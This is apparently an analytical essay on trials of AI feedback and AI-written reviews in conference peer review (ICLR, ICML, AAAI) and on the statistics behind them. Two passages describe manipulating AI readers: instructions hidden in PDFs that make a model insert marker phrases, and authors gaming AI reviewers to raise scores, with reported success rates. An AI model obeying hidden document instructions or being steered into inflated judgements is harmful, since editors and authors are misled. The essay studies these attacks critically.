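Only the first three averages differ from neutral by more than chance could easily explain, and the evidence for those is weak. The 95% confidence interval for relevance runs from about 4.05 to 4.97. After the usual correction for testing ten statements, none of the averages would differ significantly from neutral. Reviewers agreed slightly more that the feedback was inappropriate than that it was useful, but this difference could easily be due to chance too.

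Chen and colleagues found no evidence that the tool made reviewers feel less responsible for their reviews. However, they tested whether the average answer differed from neutral, and an average near neutral can hide a sizeable minority who did feel less responsible. If the answers followed a bell curve, about 30% of respondents would have agreed at least slightly that they felt less accountable. Also, 22 of the 51 respondents made no changes to their reviews, so they had little reason to feel less responsible. The answers of the 29 who did revise would have been more informative.

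### Considering a revision and making one

Chen and colleagues report that 40 of the 51 reviewers (78.4%) intended to revise their reviews and that 29 (56.9%) did. They describe this as a substantial gap between intention and action. But they asked reviewers whether they had *considered* revising, and someone can consider a change and sensibly decide against it. Some of the gap may reflect judgement rather than a failure to follow through, although one reviewer did attribute it to laziness.

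Most of the revisions were modest. Of the nineteen people who described theirs, nine mentioned adding an explanation or an example, which was the most common change. One said they had changed the wording but not the decisions. Of the eleven who explained why they hadn't revised, several thought that the review was already good enough or that the suggestions were only about wording.

More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise, with a correlation of -0.30. Chen and colleagues suggest that experienced reviewers are more confident in their first judgement and more resistant to changing a finished review. Experienced reviewers may also write better reviews, which need less revision. Choosing between these explanations would require reading the reviews, which confidentiality prevented.

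With 51 people, the true correlation could be anywhere from about -0.5 to just below zero. Chen and colleagues also tested about six background factors against both considering a revision and making one, and this was the only significant result among roughly a dozen. If none of the factors mattered and the tests were independent, there would still be a 46% chance of at least one significant result. The pattern is plausible, but the evidence isn't yet strong enough for an organizer to design a system around it.

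### Better reviews that reviewers did not value

Reviewers acknowledged that the tool made their reviews clearer and more specific but didn't find it particularly helpful, which Chen and colleagues describe as a paradox. One interviewee didn't consider the feedback very useful but had used it to polish a review, which grew from about 200 words to 250. Another appreciated the reminder to be polite when criticizing a paper.

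The interviews suggest several reasons. Reviewers saw their job as judging whether a paper was new, sound and important, and considered phrasing that judgement the easy part. They wanted help with the difficult parts, such as finding out whether a paper recycled an idea from ten or twenty years ago, or understanding the standard benchmarks in an unfamiliar field. Instead, they mostly got advice to elaborate, much of it generic.

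Timing made this worse, because the feedback arrived when reviewers thought they had finished. One said, "Once I've finished writing, I won't go back and revise again." The same person disliked the tool because it acted like a critic. Others thought extra detail could wait for the rebuttal, when the authors could ask for it if they needed it.

The survey gives little support to the paradox that reviewers recognized an improvement but denied that the feedback was useful. They rated the statement that the feedback improved their performance at 4.22 and the statement that it was useful at 4.24. If the paradox were widespread, the first rating should have been clearly higher. The evidence for it therefore comes from a few of the nine interviews.

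Even so, the interviewees' position is consistent, because the reviewer does the extra work and the authors get most of the benefit. A reviewer can accept that a comment is now easier for the authors to answer and still mind spending half an hour on the tool's feedback. So reviewers' satisfaction is a poor measure of whether feedback improves reviews, but it matters a lot for uptake, since an organizer can't make volunteers read advice they find tiresome.

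### Longer rebuttals and replies

In the ICLR trial, Thakkar and colleagues found slightly more discussion in the feedback group. If reviewers are right that details can wait for the rebuttal, there might instead have been less, because feedback could move some of the discussion earlier and leave authors less to clear up later.

| Outcome | Control group | Feedback group |
|---|---|---|
| Average author rebuttal, in words | 807 | 855 |
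| Average reviewer reply, in words | 110 | 116 |
| Reviewers who changed a score before the rebuttal | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Reviewers who changed a score during the rebuttal | 30.6% | 31.7% |
| Papers accepted | 30.8% | 32.3% |

Rebuttals were 48 words longer (6%) and reviewers' replies were 6 words longer (5.5%). Thakkar and colleagues interpret this as greater engagement and suggest that feedback made reviews clearer and more actionable, so authors could respond in more detail. They also conclude that both sides were more satisfied, but they report no measure of satisfaction.

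Their explanation accounts for only part of the increase. Feedback can make a review clearer only if the reviewer changes it, but rebuttals were also longer when reviewers received feedback and left their reviews unchanged. Those rebuttals averaged 840 words, compared with 807 in the control group and 896 for updated reviews.

Updated reviews made up 22.4% of the feedback group. If they alone caused the 48-word increase in average rebuttal length, they added about 214 words each (48 divided by 0.224). Without feedback, these reviews would then have drawn rebuttals of only about 680 words, well below the control average. That is hard to believe, because reviewers who revise seem to be more diligent than average. If the updated reviews would otherwise have drawn rebuttals of average length, they account for about 20 of the 48 words.

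The rest may come from the way authors write rebuttals. They usually answer all of a paper's reviews together, so one sharper review might lead them to write more in every answer. Or reading the feedback may have made some reviewers more active in the discussion even though they hadn't edited anything. Their replies, at 115 words, were a little longer than the control group's. More active reviewers would also lengthen the rebuttals if the rebuttal counts include the authors' follow-up messages, but the preprint doesn't describe how those messages were counted.

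Longer rebuttals can also burden authors. The agent often encouraged reviewers to ask for particular baselines, analyses or examples, and each new request needs an answer. The extra 48 words per review add up to about a million words across the feedback group. Some of them surely cleared up real confusion, but others may have explained why an unnecessary experiment wasn't feasible. A word count doesn't distinguish between these, or measure the work behind a reply, since a week-long experiment may add only two sentences.

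Six extra words in a reviewer's reply are also weak evidence of engagement, because a reviewer could add them by thanking the authors more warmly. Better measures would include the share of reviewers who replied, which the preprint doesn't report, and whether their replies dealt with the authors' arguments. Length is also becoming less informative as language models do some of the writing. Of the ICML reviewers allowed limited use of a model in 2026, 15.3% told Kim and colleagues that they had used one to understand, evaluate or answer a rebuttal.

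### Scores and acceptance

A changed score is a better sign that a reviewer took the discussion seriously. During the rebuttal period, 31.7% of reviewers in the feedback group changed at least one score, compared with 30.6% in the control group. The difference of 1.1 percentage points is about 250 reviews. If the reviews were independent, the 95% interval would be about 0.2 to 2.0 points, but reviewers of the same paper read the same rebuttals and respond to each other, so the true interval is wider and might include zero.

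Thakkar and colleagues describe the 31.7% as a share of those who "received" feedback. If they mean this literally, their comparison is not intention-to-treat.

On average, scores moved by about the same amount whether or not reviewers received feedback, both before and during the rebuttal. This is reassuring, because the agent commented only on weaknesses and questions, and elaborating on a paper's faults might have made reviewers harsher. Among reviewers who received feedback, those who updated their reviews were more likely than the others to lower their soundness score before the rebuttal. Later they raised most of their scores by more than the others did. But these reviewers chose to update, so neither pattern shows that the feedback had an effect.

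ICLR accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review assigned to feedback and 30.8% of papers with none. Thakkar and colleagues report that the difference was not statistically significant and conclude that feedback did not substantially change acceptance rates. The preprint gives no interval, but the three equal groups of papers imply about 7,702 papers with feedback and 3,851 without. In percentage points, the interval is approximately

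$$1.5 \pm 1.96 \times 100\sqrt{\frac{0.323 \times 0.677}{7{,}702} + \frac{0.308 \times 0.692}{3{,}851}} = 1.5 \pm 1.8$$

The data are compatible with anything from a fall of 0.3 points in the acceptance rate to a rise of 3.3. "Not significant" means only that this range includes zero. An effect of 3 points would fit the result as well as no effect, since both are 1.5 points from the estimate. A rise of 3 points would mean about one extra acceptance for every ten, which authors would consider substantial. The trial also had little chance of detecting a smaller effect, because a true difference would have to be about 2.6 points for a trial of this size to detect it 80% of the time.

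The true effect of feedback on acceptance is probably closer to zero than to 3 points, because average scores from nearly 45,000 reviews show no sign of an increase. Feedback could plausibly help a paper by making criticisms more specific, since authors can answer a specific criticism more easily than a vague one, and a reviewer who gets a good answer may raise the score.

Thakkar and colleagues combine the papers for which all reviews were assigned to feedback with those for which half were. A simple check would be to compare the acceptance rates of the two groups. If feedback raises acceptance, the first group should have the higher rate.

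Any advantage would also partly disappear if every paper's reviewers got feedback. A conference that accepts about a third of its submissions can't raise every paper's chances, so a benefit in the trial might have lowered the chances of papers in the control group. Zou and Thakkar see the lack of a significant difference as consistent with the agent's purpose, which was to improve the discussion, not to argue for or against papers. But even identical acceptance rates wouldn't show that decisions stayed the same, because better reviews could lead area chairs to reject 100 weak papers and accept 100 strong ones instead.

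### Permission to use a language model at ICML 2026

ICML's 2026 trial also measured scores and decisions, but it tested rules for reviewers' own use of language models rather than model feedback on reviews. Kim and colleagues compared a ban on language models with a permissive policy. The permissive policy let reviewers use a model to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own text, but not to judge the paper, suggest criticisms or draft the review.

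The organizers randomized both papers and reviewers. They switched a random tenth (1,686) of the 16,877 papers whose authors had agreed to the permissive policy to the ban. Separately, they randomly assigned reviewers who accepted either policy and whose papers all allowed the permissive one, with 1,008 going to the ban and 912 to the permissive policy. They then compared the two groups' reviews on the 940 papers that had at least one reviewer from each.

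| Outcome | Papers: ban | Papers: permissive | Reviewers of the same paper: permissive minus ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% | – |
| Score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 | +0.002 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 | +0.004 |
| Length in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 | +199 |
| Quality rating by area chairs | -0.05 | +0.03 | -0.007 |

The policy made almost no difference to scores. The 95% interval for its effect on paper scores runs from about -0.02 to +0.05 on the six-point scale, which rules out any effect an author would notice. The acceptance result is less precise and is consistent with a rise or fall of up to about two percentage points.

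Earlier evidence had suggested the opposite. *Detecting LLM-generated peer reviews* cites an analysis by Latona and colleagues, who estimated that at least 15.8% of reviews at ICLR 2024 were AI-assisted and found that those reviews often gave higher scores. But that analysis couldn't separate the effect of using a model from the effect of which reviewers chose to use one. A reviewer in a hurry, for example, may both use a chatbot and score generously. The estimate may also include reviews written largely by a model, which neither ICML policy allowed.

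Permission made reviews about 7% longer in the comparison of papers and 5.5% longer in the comparison of reviewers. The quality ratings are harder to interpret because area chairs rated reviews of permissive papers slightly higher, by 0.08 on a scale adjusted for how generous each area chair was, but rated the two groups of reviewers about the same.

These two results don't necessarily conflict. Only 560 papers had ratings from both groups of reviewers, and the interval for that difference runs from -0.11 to +0.10, which includes 0.08. The comparison of papers is more precise, but the reviewers also differed between the two policies. Only papers under the permissive policy could go to reviewers who had asked for it, and those reviewers may write longer reviews under any policy. The comparison of reviewers avoids this problem because everyone in it had accepted either policy.

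Length may explain some of the higher ratings, since area chairs are known to prefer long reviews. When Kim and colleagues adjusted for length, the difference fell from 0.08 to 0.04. They treat this result as exploratory because longer reviews may also be better.

Reviewers were much more positive. Among those who used a model, 76.2% said it had improved their reviews and 76.3% said it had saved time. If the improvements were as common as reviewers thought, the area chairs barely noticed them. The ICLR reviewers were less positive about the feedback they received, although two independent researchers thought it worked well. People may prefer help they ask for to unrequested advice, so their opinions are a poor way to choose between the two.

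### Rules that many reviewers broke

In the ICML survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used a language model. Under the permissive policy, 36.5% reported at least one use that the rules explicitly prohibited. About a quarter of the permissive group had brainstormed feedback, questions or edge cases with a model, 16.2% had used one to draft an outline or part of the review, and 14.8% had asked one for the paper's strengths or weaknesses.

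These figures may be too low. Only about 7% of the reviewers and chairs responded, and winners of the conference's top award for reviewing were overrepresented. The organizers also excluded anyone they had already caught breaking the ban. They caught people by hiding instructions in the PDFs for any model reading the file to include two unusual phrases in its output. They rejected 497 papers by 398 reviewers caught this way, but the method flagged only about 1.5% of the reviews written under the ban.

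Pangram, a detector of machine-written text, gave a much higher estimate. It classified 48.2% of reviews by people randomly assigned to the ban as human-written, compared with 35.4% for those assigned to the permissive policy. Such detectors often mistake polished human writing for a model's, so the 48.2% figure doesn't mean that half the reviewers broke the ban. The 13-point difference between the groups is more reliable, because it should reflect the policy rather than the detector's tendency to over-flag.

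It also affects how much the trial can show. Under one policy 91.5% of reviewers said they used a model, and under the other 22.5% did, but the detector suggests a smaller change in what they wrote. Kim and colleagues are right that the policy changed behaviour, so the lack of an effect on scores can't simply mean that everyone ignored the rules. But if most reviewers behaved the same way under either policy, even a large effect of using a model would be hard to detect. The near-zero results are for the effect of allowing model use, and the effect of using a model could be larger.

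NeurIPS should get better evidence on how reviewers use models from its 2026 experiment. Participating reviewers work with a model through an OpenReview interface that logs everything they type and the model returns. Reviewers and authors must consent, so the participants may not be typical. Reviewers in the unassisted condition could also still use another chatbot.

Rules that depend on what people do in private seem to be only partly effective. Common reasons for breaking them were workload, time pressure, and uncertainty about what was allowed. For example, a reviewer may legitimately ask a model to explain a proof and receive an unrequested criticism that one step looks wrong. The permissive policy didn't specify whether reviewers could use a model to check technical correctness, and 40.7% of them did.

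A conference that set rules for using review feedback would face the same difficulty. It could tell reviewers to form their own view before reading any suggestions, and sending feedback only after they submit their reviews helps enforce that. But a rule against adopting suggestions they don't really agree with would be almost impossible to enforce.

However, none of the reviewers in the ICML trial received feedback, so the trial can't show whether feedback works or whether it is harmless. A reviewer who opens a chatbot chooses what to ask and may be trying to save time, whereas the ICLR agent chose which comments to question and asked reviewers to do more work. Access to a chatbot could therefore leave decisions unchanged even if the agent's feedback changed them.

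### Reviewers who expect a check

Reviewers may also change what they do because they expect feedback. In *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review*, the economist Gans (2026) considers machine assessments of papers and argues that human reviews are valuable for what they add to the machine's report. Two reviewers who read the same report may repeat its mistakes, investigate similar issues and miss the same problems. Holding the report back until they have submitted their reviews doesn't entirely solve this, because reviewers who know what the machine will check can still change what they investigate.

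That could be an improvement or a loss, depending on how good the machine is. Suppose a reviewer working alone would find half of a paper's statistical errors. Told that a machine will check the statistics, the reviewer spends the time on the paper's novelty instead. If the machine finds 90% of the errors, the paper gets a better check on both counts. If it finds 30%, the statistics get a worse check than before, and nobody may realize it. (These numbers are invented.)

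Expecting feedback gives reviewers a reason to adjust their effort. One reviewer might submit a quick draft and wait to be told which comments are vague, while another might write more carefully to avoid being corrected. Relying on the ICLR agent to catch problems in a quick draft would be risky, because the agent seldom commented on misunderstandings.

The ICLR trial couldn't detect either response. Zou had announced the system before the trial, and reviewers in both groups wrote their first drafts without knowing whether they would get feedback. Any change caused by expecting feedback would be the same in both groups, so Thakkar and colleagues couldn't detect it by comparing them. The system was also new to reviewers. After several years of using it, they would have a better idea of what it catches and what they could leave to it.

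*Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026) presents an economic model of a related problem with AI-written reports. In the model, potential reviewers differ in how conscientious they are, and each decides whether to accept an invitation and whether to make a real effort. As AI gets better at producing plausible reports, more people accept because reviewing is easier, but average effort falls, so the journal gets less information even though it receives more reports. This theoretical result has not been tested on data from real journals.

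Feedback could cause a milder version of this. Area chairs can currently take a vague review as a hint that the reviewer didn't read the paper closely. If a tool supplies precise questions for the reviewer to paste in, area chairs lose that hint, even though the reviewer has read no more of the paper.

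## Having the model review the paper itself

An AI review doesn't depend on how closely a human reviewer read the paper, because the model reads the paper and writes its own criticisms. Feedback on a human's review can only address criticisms the reviewer has already made. But an AI review gives authors and area chairs one more review to read. Some of it will be wrong, and they can't ask its writer what a comment meant.

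### One AI review for every paper at AAAI

AAAI ran the largest test so far, between August and November 2025. In the first of two review rounds, each of 22,977 papers received one labelled AI review alongside its human reviews. The AI review gave no score or recommendation and replaced no human reviewer. Senior committee members could use it when deciding which papers advanced to the second round. Authors could respond to it only in the second round, so those whose papers were rejected in the first could not respond.

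Biswas and colleagues built the system on GPT-5, an OpenAI model, with high reasoning effort. It worked in steps:

1. A separate model converted the PDF into text with proper notation for equations and tables, which GPT-5 had misread when it had only the PDF.
2. GPT-5 examined the paper five times, for its story (the problem, the claimed gap in earlier work and the contribution), presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. Each stage had the findings of the earlier ones. The model could run Python code to check evaluations and mathematics, and could search the web for related work.
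3. It combined the findings into a draft review, compared the draft with the paper, listed unsupported claims and factual problems, and revised.
4. A smaller model screened the result for offensive language, leaked author names and missing sections, and people inspected whatever it flagged.

The whole run took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper, which OpenAI covered. ICLR's feedback cost about 50 cents per review, or around $2 for a paper with four reviews, so reviewing a paper was cheaper than giving feedback on its reviews. Biswas and colleagues found no invented references, a common worry about such systems, in a sample of 100 reviews with 1,356 citations. The only citation mistake they found was a real paper credited to the wrong venue.

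### Finding seeded errors

The organizers tested the system before launch on papers written to contain particular mathematical or logical errors, according to AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025). Biswas and colleagues later built a larger test, called SPECS after the five stages. They had a language model alter the source files of 120 papers from the previous year's conference, adding one error at a time, which produced 783 altered papers. The full system and a single-prompt baseline each reviewed every altered paper, and another model judged whether each review had identified the error.

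| Type of seeded error | Single prompt | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All | 43% | 64% |

The extra stages helped the model catch about 500 of the 783 errors, compared with 336 for the single prompt. But the later steps dropped some errors that earlier ones had found. The stage devoted to significance found 82 of the 154 errors of that type, and the final review mentioned only 69.

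The benchmark measures only recall, so a system that made fifty criticisms of every paper would probably score very well while being useless to the authors. Errors that one model inserts may also be easier for another model to find than researchers' real mistakes, which usually come with a plausible argument. No human reviewers took the test, so there is no human score on the same papers to compare with the 64%.

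### A survey that favored the AI reviews

Biswas and colleagues also invited authors and committee members to rate reviews on a five-point scale, and got 5,834 responses. Respondents rated AI reviews higher on six of nine criteria, with the largest gaps for identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the respondent hadn't considered (0.61). They rated human reviews better on the other three, judging AI reviews more likely to overemphasize minor issues, contain technical errors and make wrong or unhelpful suggestions.

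Committee members supplied 71% of the ratings of AI reviews, while authors supplied 65% of the ratings of human ones. This makes the pooled gaps rough, but the difference in raters can't fully explain them, because authors favored the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did.

Authors may also have preferred the AI reviews because they tend to favor reviews that recommend acceptance, and at AAAI only the human reviewers recommended rejecting papers. But authors whose papers were accepted also preferred the AI reviews, at least on thoroughness. Few authors took part, and their 575 responses about AI reviews cover at most 2.5% of the papers.

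Committee members' answers suggest that the AI and human reviews had different strengths. About 47% agreed that the AI review found something a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it missed something a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said it changed their evaluation of the paper.

In written comments, the most common complaint was weak judgement of a paper's novelty, significance and impact. This is consistent with the benchmark, where the system did worst on significance. Nitpicking and excessive length were also among the top five complaints. Both result from thoroughness, and an organizer could reduce them by limiting how many criticisms the system may make.

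### Experts rate 2,960 criticisms

Survey respondents rated whole reviews, so their answers don't show how many of the individual criticisms were right. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours checking criticisms one at a time. The criticisms came from reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*. The publisher had released the original human reviews, and three models also reviewed the submitted versions. Each model could open the supplementary files and the code, search the web (with the publisher's sites blocked) and make up to five criticisms per paper.

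A scientist from the paper's subfield first judged whether a criticism was correct, meaning that the problem existed and the reviewer had stated it clearly. If so, the scientist rated its significance from 0 to 2. If it had any significance, the scientist then judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. A criticism passed overall if it was correct, was rated 2 for significance and had enough evidence. The scientists also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

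| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance | Enough evidence | Passed overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |

GPT-5.2 was wrong nearly twice as often as the best human reviewer, but it scored higher on the overall measure because its criticisms mattered more. The other two models did not differ significantly from the best human.

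The 60% is a share, so a reviewer can raise it by leaving out weak points. The models had to choose their five best criticisms, whereas the human reviewers had no limit and often included small corrections. By count, the top-rated humans received 544 overall passes and GPT-5.2 received 259. When the scientists compared whole reviews, they judged GPT-5.2 to match or exceed the best human on 48.6% of papers. "About as good as the best of three reviewers" is therefore a fairer summary than the gap between 60% and 48%, and still a remarkable result for a model that is now a year old.

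The labels are somewhat unreliable, even though they took 469 hours of work. Two scientists independently rated 908 of the criticisms and agreed on correctness 86% of the time, but they marked most criticisms correct, so they would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance. They agreed on significance 60% of the time. Labeling errors mostly cancel out in averages over 82 papers, but a single label is weak evidence of whether that criticism is correct.

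Kim, Yoon and colleagues sorted 260 complaints from the scientists about the models' reviews into 16 recurring weaknesses. The most common was a lack of knowledge about what a field considers normal. For example, GPT-5.2 faulted a particle physics paper for not publishing everything needed to reproduce its analysis. The paper did leave material out, but the expert pointed out that CERN keeps such material internally and doesn't expect authors to release it. The models also reported things as missing that were in the paper, a mistake behind many misinformed points in human reviews too. Claude Opus 4.5 objected that a study of air pollution hadn't corrected a known bias in climate models, although the paper describes the correction in eight lines and an equation.

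The models did best at laborious checking. They caught faulty statistical assumptions and read the submitted code, which one expert admitted to rarely doing because it takes so long. In a physics paper, only GPT-5.2, out of all the human and AI reviewers, checked whether the equations and the algorithm made clear which form of the central method the researchers had used. It found that readers couldn't tell.

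### How much an AI review adds

No human reviewer had raised about 26% of the models' criticisms. Of these, 82% were correct and 48% passed overall. At 4.2 criticisms per AI review, that is about one new and fully sound criticism for every two reviews. This is a useful return for about a dollar, though someone has to read the other seven criticisms to find it.

Adding a second and third model helps less than adding the first. Kim, Yoon and colleagues paired every criticism in one review with every criticism in another review of the same paper. The two criticisms were the same in 21% of pairs when both reviewers were models, and in 3% when both were humans.

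Part of that sevenfold gap comes from the length of the lists. Human reviewers made about nine criticisms each. If no reviewer makes the same criticism twice, each criticism can match at most one item in another reviewer's list, so the pair rate couldn't exceed about 11% for two humans but could reach 24% for two models. The chance that a given criticism appears in another reviewer's list is easier to interpret. It was 26% for two humans, and the pair rate for models implies between 60% and 90%. By that measure, models repeat each other's criticisms about three times as often as people do.

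The models' reviews still repeat each other a lot. One AI reviewer covered 27% of a human reviewer's criticisms, about as much as a second human did, so replacing one person with one model would reduce a panel's variety only a little. Three models together covered only 46%. An organizer who replaced all three human reviewers would lose more than half of the criticisms that people make, and the three models would miss many of the same problems, which matters even more when the document is a safety evaluation.

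Newer models have not obviously improved on this. The same researchers built an automatic benchmark, PeerReview Bench, in which a model applies the scientists' criteria. Recall is the share of the humans' sound criticisms that the model also makes. Claude Opus 4.7 scored about the same as Opus 4.5, with 71% precision and 39% recall. GPT-5.4 had far higher precision than either, at 94%, but lower recall, at 27%. The benchmark gives no credit for finding problems that the human reviewers missed, so it understates what these models can contribute.

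### King and Worthington's case for AI reviews

Official journal reviews may be a low bar, since busy, unpaid people write them. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) sets a higher one with reviews from Harvard's rapidPeer service, which pays outside experts well to read faculty members' drafts in full and write long, constructive reviews. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the review they received as high or very high quality. The researchers took all 134 of these reviews, covering 124 manuscripts, and had Claude Opus 4.8 review the same manuscripts twice, once with the human reviewers' instructions and no tools, and once with a purpose-written prompt and web search.

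GPT-5.5, from a different company, then judged each pair of reviews without knowing which was which. It compared them in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times. King and Worthington report that the AI review ranked higher in 87% to 100% of pairs, both overall and in each of seven areas such as methods and framing. At first, GPT-5.5 saw only the two reviews. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that when GPT-5.5 also had the manuscript, it preferred the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs.

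The AI reviews' near-perfect record may mean that the judge was responding to some feature they all share, such as length or style. But the AI reviews kept their advantage when King and Worthington compared only reviews of similar length, and when they rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style. They also asked three former journal editors to judge ten of the pairs blind, and the editors chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements (Turner, 2026, *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*). This is the most persuasive part of the evidence because it can't be explained by models preferring text written by models, although ten manuscripts is a small sample.

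The AI reviews also contained about a third as many incorrect claims as the human ones. This seems to contradict the scientists in the *Nature* comparison, who found the models less accurate than the best human reviewer. Opus 4.8 is a newer model, which may explain some of the difference. The two studies also checked accuracy differently. King and Worthington compared each review's claims with the manuscript. GPT-5.2's remark about the particle physics paper would have passed that test because the material was absent, and only someone who knew the field could see why the remark was irrelevant.

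### Who judged, and who has to reply

Most criticism has focused on the judges. *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) collects several objections, including that few of the papers were qualitative, that a model had produced the criteria for comparison, and that the editors may not have known the papers' fields. Erz still accepts that models are excellent at reviewing papers, and uses them to review drafts before sending the drafts to colleagues.

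In *Is AI review better than human review?*, the computational biologist Heng Li (2026) argues that editors who haven't studied a paper as closely as its authors or reviewers can't tell whether a criticism concerns something central to it. Li cites a study by Lemberger and colleagues in which authors rated human reviews higher than AI reviews on everything except clarity and politeness.

For the other judge, GPT-5.5, Li relies on *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026), which was published months before King and Worthington's work but bears directly on using one company's model to judge another's. In that study, AI reviewers based on GPT and Claude reviewed 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. The models' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other and at only 0.15 with human scores, so a judge from a different company is less independent than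 it appears. The models also reused stock questions. "How does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 22% of the papers, while no phrase in the human reviews reached even 1%.

Baumann and colleagues also found that human scores predicted ICLR's decisions better than scores from AI-written reviews did. This is weaker evidence that humans judge papers better than it appears, because area chairs base their decisions partly on reviewers' scores and may have discounted reviews that read as machine-written. Human scores would therefore predict decisions better even if they were no more accurate about a paper's quality.

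Li also objects that journals usually require authors to answer every point in a review, and Li has seen an AI review with more than 30. Authors at AAAI didn't have to answer the AI review point by point, and King and Worthington's authors were getting optional advice on a draft. An author who enjoys a long list of suggestions when they don't have to answer each one can still dread getting that list from a journal. Li concludes that no study has tested AI reviews in a standard review cycle, and none of the evidence here contradicts that.

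Figures from PeerReview Bench give an idea of the burden. OpenAIReview, a publicly available reviewing tool, made 18.6 criticisms per paper, of which about eight failed the benchmark's test of being correct, significant and well supported. An author forced to reply would have to deal with all eight. The researchers' own tool made 7.4 criticisms per paper and more than 95% passed, so long and padded reviews aren't inevitable. (They designed both the tool and the benchmark, which may flatter it.)

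However, Li suggests that journals consider automatic feedback on human reviews, citing the ICLR trial. Someone can distrust AI reviews but welcome AI feedback on human ones, because the human reviewer still decides what the authors must answer.

King and Worthington acknowledge that they didn't measure whether papers improved after revision, or what would happen if many journals switched to AI reviews. Their case is strongest for giving advice to authors, which is rapidPeer's purpose. Its reviewers don't have to decide whether a journal should publish a paper, and Turner argues that an accountable editor should keep that decision.

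### Raising the score without improving the science

Once an AI review affects decisions, authors have a reason to tailor their papers to the model. Baumann and colleagues found that authors could raise AI reviewers' scores by 0.45 points on average without improving the research. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026) reports larger effects. Its strongest attack succeeded about 38% of the time, and more than half the time when the original AI review had recommended rejection. On a ten-point scale, it raised ratings by 1.31 points with one model and 0.88 with another. Both were small, cheap models, so the attack may succeed less often against a system like AAAI's.

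AAAI took some precautions. Its reviews gave no score that authors could try to inflate, and the organizers kept the prompts secret and tested the system against manipulated papers, though they haven't published success rates. King and Worthington's proposal for journals would give up some of this protection. As Turner describes it, a journal would publish its official prompt, and authors would revise until they were satisfied, then submit the final AI review with a letter about any remaining disagreements. Some of those changes would improve the review without improving the paper. The plan includes a second AI review from a private prompt, which would help the editor spot them.

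Manipulation matters least when only the authors see the review, since they would be fooling themselves, as with the PAT feedback that ICML offered authors in January 2026. ACL Rolling Review explained that EMNLP, a large computational linguistics conference, also planned to give authors AI feedback in 2026, separately from the REVAS pilot. University of Texas at Austin's *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Peer Reviews at EMNLP 2026* (2026) describes a study meant to compare the usefulness and accuracy of reports from different AI tools, but no results seem to have appeared.

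### Checking the paper or checking the review

Suppose 100 papers each contain one serious flaw. The reviewers notice 40 of the flaws but describe 20 of those too vaguely for the authors to act on. Perfect feedback on the reviews would make those 20 descriptions clear enough, but it would do nothing about the 60 flaws that nobody noticed. If only 27% of reviewers revised their reviews, as at ICLR, about five of the 20 descriptions would improve.

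An AI review that finds 64% of flaws, the rate for AAAI's seeded errors, would catch about 38 of the 60 and 13 of the vague 20. Even at half that rate it would catch 26 in total. With five criticisms per paper and GPT-5.2's error rate of 14%, the authors would also receive about 70 mistaken criticisms. (The numbers of papers and flaws are invented.)

Having the model check the paper works better when reviewers miss a lot and the flaws are ones that models can find, such as errors in statistics, code or mathematics. Having it check the review is better when reviewers know things the model doesn't, such as the norms of a subfield or the importance of a result, but express them badly. Checking the review is also the only one of the two approaches that addresses rude or careless reviews.

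| | Review feedback | AI review |
|---|---|---|
| Can catch | Vague, rude or sometimes mistaken comments | Flaws in the paper, including some that nobody noticed |
| Usually misses | Anything the reviewer overlooked | Field norms, novelty, importance |
| Who answers for the text | The reviewer | Nobody, unless the organizers assign someone |
| Who sees a wrong output | The reviewer, and the program chairs at ICLR | The authors and everyone deciding on the paper |
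| Likely harm from a wrong output | The reviewer weakens or drops a valid criticism | Authors waste time, or a sound paper loses support |

Responsibility is the hardest problem to fix in AI reviews. An area chair can ask a reviewer what a pasted-in suggestion means, but nobody can be asked to defend a criticism in an AI review until someone on the committee adopts it. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), which surveyed the AI policies of 111 conferences and journals, recommends that people keep authority over consequential decisions. Many reviewers seem uneasy even about AI reviews that leave those decisions to people. In a survey that Baumann and colleagues cite, 56% of ICLR 2025 reviewers did not support official AI-generated reviews.

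Authors can see a wrong criticism in an AI review, and can rebut it if the conference lets them reply before it makes a decision. They never see a valid criticism that a reviewer deleted because of wrong feedback. But most reviewers ignore the feedback, so each mistake in it is less likely to have any effect. Mistakes in AI reviews reach every paper directly, and a model that tends to make a particular mistake, such as demanding data that a field never releases, will repeat it across thousands of papers.

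A conference could use both, since together they cost a few dollars per paper. It would be sensible to first give authors a private AI review before submission, when a mistake wastes only some reading time, and then offer reviewers feedback after they have written their own reviews. If the committee also receives an AI review, AAAI's label and lack of a score are worth copying. The conference should also limit the AI review to about five criticisms and let every author reply before the first rejections, without requiring them to answer each point.

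## Checking alignment research with language models

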